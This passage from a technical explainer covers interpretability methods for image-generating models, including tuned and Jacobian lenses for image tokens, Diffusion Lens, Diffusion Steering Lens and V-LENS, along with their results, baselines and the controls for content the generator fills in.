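A lens for image tokens would have to be trained on states at positions that predict image tokens. In Chameleon, text and image states lie in separate regions of the residual stream, so a translator trained on text would receive inputs unlike its training data. The training data should exclude row markers. VAR needs separate translators for its scales, and a masked model that generates an image in several rounds may need separate ones for early and late rounds.

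The translator also has to feed the output head that the model uses for images. In Janus-Pro, this is the image head, including its nonlinear step. In Infinity, which predicts bits, the training target would be the model's final probability for each bit. If the model uses guidance, a researcher could translate the prompted and unprompted states separately, then combine their scores as the model does.

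A Jacobian lens sums over later positions, so its reading for the current cell includes the state's effects on later cells. For example, a state can raise the score for grass three rows further down. To draw a grid with one token per cell, the researcher should include only the derivative at the same position (t′ = t). The full sum measures which tokens the state makes more likely anywhere in the rest of the image.

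Each of the original tuned lenses was trained on about 65 million positions, equivalent to 64,000 images of 1,024 tokens. As with probes, the evaluation needs whole images held out of training.

Two baselines would show how much of a good reading comes from the layer. One is a translator with only the constant vector, which can learn which tokens are common but receives no information about the picture. The other, as with probes, is a full translator trained on the input embeddings. A reading from layer 6 is informative only if it does better than both.

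### Drawing the states of a text encoder

Diffusion generators such as Stable Diffusion have no codebook, but they can still make hidden states visible. They use a separate transformer, the text encoder, to turn the prompt into hidden states that guide the drawing. In the method of Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Lens*, the generator receives the encoder's states from an earlier layer instead:

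image = Diff(norm(x(l)))

x(l) denotes the states at all prompt positions, and Diff denotes the whole diffusion process. The only conversion is the encoder's own final normalisation, so nothing needs training.

In Deep Floyd, one of the two generators tested, single objects appeared between layers 4 and 16 of the encoder, and single objects with a specified colour appeared between layers 16 and 20. Prompts with two coloured objects produced correct pictures only from around layers 20 to 24. Pictures from earlier layers often had the right objects and colours in the wrong combination. Familiar animals appeared as early as layer 8, and rare ones appeared mostly near the top of the encoder.

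When the final picture was wrong for a prompt with one coloured object or a simple spatial relation, an earlier layer had produced a correct one about 80% of the time. This figure is somewhat generous, because a correct picture from any one of several earlier layers counted. Still, it suggests the encoder sometimes loses a combination it had already formed. These pictures come from a text prompt's states, so they don't show how the generator builds an image.

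Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) applied the method to an image encoder in *Decoding Vision Transformers* and tried to draw what single attention heads contribute. They used a large CLIP model with 48 layers as the encoder and Kandinsky 2.2, which can draw from CLIP's output, as the generator. Pictures drawn from whole hidden states began to resemble the input photograph around layer 30, but most pictures drawn from a single head's output looked alike and had little to do with the photograph.

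Their solution, the Diffusion Steering Lens, compares two runs, one on the photograph and one on random noise. Let u be a head's output for the photograph and u* its output for the noise. The method starts from the noise run and replaces the head's output with

u(new) = u* + 100 (u − u*)

All later heads and MLPs are fixed at their outputs from the noise run, so they can't respond to the change. The head's output can reach the end only through the residual stream, as in direct attribution. The picture shows the head's direct effect, but not how large that effect normally is, because the factor of 100 makes even a weak head look strong.

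The researchers checked the pictures by removing heads. They pasted an object such as a flower onto photographs and used another model to find the heads whose pictures showed a flower. Removing these heads moved the encoder's output back towards that of the original photograph. This worked better than removing the same number of random heads from the same layers, and almost as well as removing heads chosen by their measured effect. Some heads with clear pictures made little difference when removed alone, perhaps because other heads compensated.

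No one has tried the method on image tokens, where it could be simpler. A token generator's own output head could score the amplified output, and the tokenizer's decoder could draw the result without a diffusion model.

### Drawing the states of words with image tokens

The third drawing method, the V-LENS, works on generators that do use image tokens. *The Elephant in the Question* introduced it in November 2026. The method replaces "thing" in the request "a photo of a thing" with a word's hidden state, and the model draws the result. Liquid and Janus-Pro attend to the inserted state while they generate image tokens.

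The pictures show only the states of words, but the model predicts image tokens from the states at image positions. The V-LENS therefore can't show at which layer a token for dark fur becomes the most likely prediction.

A state from one layer may not fit another, so the method adjusts it first. Let μ(l) be the average state at layer l and σ(l) the typical spread of each number around that average. R is the layer where the state goes in, and s(R) is the usual distance of states there from their average. The rescaled state is

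v = μ(R) + s(R) Dz / ‖Dz‖, with z = x(l) − μ(l)

D multiplies each number in z by its spread at layer R divided by its spread at layer l. Suppose z is (6, 2), the spreads at layer l are 2 and 1, and those at layer R are 1 and 2. Then Dz is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the usual distance s(R) is 10, the method doubles Dz to (6, 8) and adds the average state of layer R.

These statistics all come from ordinary text, and nothing is trained on pictures. The insertion layer is the one at which the model draws the most of 12 test words correctly, or the latest such layer if several tie. This is layer 6 of 28 for Liquid and layer 8 of 30 for Janus-Pro.

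One test uses words with two meanings, such as "bat". A word passes only if the same sentence yields pictures of both meanings, in this case the animal and the baseball bat. Averaged over two orders of the sentence, 12 of 20 words passed with Liquid and 11.5 with Janus-Pro. The chance level was about 6 for both models.

Janus-Pro did much worse than Liquid on questions that describe an object without naming it. It answered 6 of 16 correctly in words, and the V-LENS drew the object for 4 of those 6 at layer 8 and for at most 2 at any other layer. When a plain sentence named the object, Janus-Pro could draw 14 of 15 objects at layers 8 to 18, so it wasn't generally unable to draw from hidden states.

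The comparison with simpler methods covers three other models, BAGEL, Show-o2 and SenseNova-U1, which draw by diffusion or similar methods instead of predicting image tokens. The table gives the share of test questions for which the unnamed object appeared in a picture, averaged over the three models.

| Inserted into the drawing request | Object drawn |
|---|---|
| The word itself, without its state from the question | 0.03 |
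| State after the final normalisation | 0.11 |
| State copied unchanged | 0.25 |
| State translated by an average Jacobian | 0.27 |
| State rescaled by the V-LENS | 0.33 |

Rescaling helped less consistently than the averages suggest. Its whole advantage over the unchanged copy came from Show-o2, where it succeeded on 15 of 30 questions and the unchanged copy on 8. BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 had the same counts with either method. For words with two meanings, the unchanged copy did slightly better, succeeding on 154 of 240 sentences against 145. An unchanged copy is therefore a sensible first choice in any new model.

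A stricter test uses 30 pairs of descriptions that end in the same word. For instance, a description of an elephant and one of a walrus both end in "tusks". A pair counts as a success only if both pictures are right. BAGEL succeeded on 2 pairs, SenseNova-U1 on 4, HunyuanImage-3.0 on 6 and Show-o2 on 8. Only the last two results were significantly above chance.

The V-LENS and the text lenses found the unnamed object in different places. A text lens succeeded if its ten most likely tokens included the beginning of the object's name. In the table, "Last word" means the last word of the description, read at the insertion layer. "Later" means the best result at any later position and layer.

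| Model (questions) | V-LENS, last word | Best text lens, last word | V-LENS, later | Plain lens, later | Tuned lens, later | Jacobian lens, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL (15) | 10 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Show-o2 (15) | 10 | 0 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| SenseNova-U1 (14) | 10 | 4 | 13 | 13 | 6 | 14 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 (12) | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 | Not tested |

At the last word of the description, only the pictures were reliable. At later positions, the text lenses did as well as the pictures in BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 and far better in HunyuanImage-3.0. The two kinds of score aren't directly comparable, since the models that judged the pictures only had to choose among a few options. The tuned lens may have done poorly because it was trained on only 200 passages.

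### Content that the state may not contain

All these methods can produce a correct word or picture from a state that doesn't yet contain it, because the trained translator in the tuned lens, or the generator in the drawing methods, supplies the missing part.

| Method | What has to be fitted | Output | Use on single components | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens | A matrix and a vector per layer, by training | Token scores | Possible, with the constant vector as a separate term | The translator predicts the output from information that the model doesn't use |
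| Jacobian lens | An average of derivatives per layer | Token scores | Yes, including average effects through later layers | Averaging hides meanings that depend on context |
| J++ | Averages for eight clusters, weighted with labelled questions | Token scores | Yes, as for the Jacobian lens | The result depends on the chosen questions |
| Diffusion Lens | Nothing | Picture of a whole prompt | Poor results for single heads | The generator fills in likely content |
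| Diffusion Steering Lens | Nothing | Picture of one component's output | Yes, this is its purpose | Amplification makes weak components look important |
| V-LENS | Averages and spreads per layer | Picture of one word's state | Not tested | Later layers finish an inference while drawing |

Toker and colleagues argue that their final normalisation adds no information to the state, while a learned map might. This is true of the normalisation, but the diffusion model that follows has learned much about what usually appears in pictures. For the prompt "a black bird and a green bear", the bear was black at every layer. The pictures alone can't show whether the encoder never linked "green" to the bear or the generator drew a familiar black bear from an unclear state.

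For the V-LENS, the problem is greater because the inserted state passes through most of the model again. Suppose the state of "animal" in a question contains only the description "biggest land animal". The remaining 22 layers of Liquid could derive "elephant" from this description, just as they would from a written prompt. A picture of an elephant would then show that the state contains enough information to identify the animal, even if the model hadn't yet identified it when processing the question.

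Some controls in *The Elephant in the Question* limit this explanation. Inserting the word "animal" without its state from the question almost never produced the right object, so the generator wasn't relying on the word alone. In another test, the prompt told Show-o2 to copy an unrelated sentence while "thinking" about a bicycle. The state of the word "the" in its copy produced a bicycle in all three attempts, but never did when the prompt named a rose instead or left out the thinking instruction.

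The strongest control compares two layers at the same position. Just before Show-o2's answer, the V-LENS drew the unnamed object for 11 of 15 questions at layer 24 and for none at layer 27. The model could still draw all 15 objects from their names at both layers. The generator and the drawing request were also the same, so the difference must come from the states. Presumably, the state represented the answer instead of the object by layer 27.

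Other controls show that the generator or the words themselves contribute to the picture. In Liquid, the V-LENS drew the right object for 2 of 13 questions from the state entering the first layer. That state is only the input embedding of one word, so it can't contain the rest of the question. In Show-o2, a sentence such as "She sheared it", which doesn't mention a sheep, led to a picture of the intended object in 27 of 90 attempts.

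A missing picture is even harder to interpret, because how well a state can be drawn evidently doesn't show how well the model can use it. BAGEL correctly identified in words what "it" referred to in 78% of short texts, but the V-LENS drew the right object for both texts of a pair in only 2% of pairs. The researchers then trained small additions to the model's early layers so that the state of "it" would produce the right picture. The success rate for pairs rose to 86%, but the share of correct answers in words fell slightly, to 74%.

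Interventions can test a translated reading directly. Zahedi and colleagues used them on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" With the Jacobian lens, they found "Texas" at both the "Dallas" position and the answer position. Replacing the state's name at the city's position could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases, but the model didn't use the copy at the answer position.

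The same test would work for image tokens. Let d be the average output row of the dark-fur tokens minus that of the light-fur tokens. At layer l, a tuned lens reads this difference along the direction A(l)ᵀd, and a Jacobian lens reads it along J(l)ᵀd, where ᵀ denotes the transpose. A researcher could erase one of these directions from the states at the relevant cells, run the remaining layers, and compare the change in the log ratio D with the change after random edits of the same size. If D changes no more than after the random edits, the preference for dark fur may have come from the translator, or the model may have another copy of it elsewhere.
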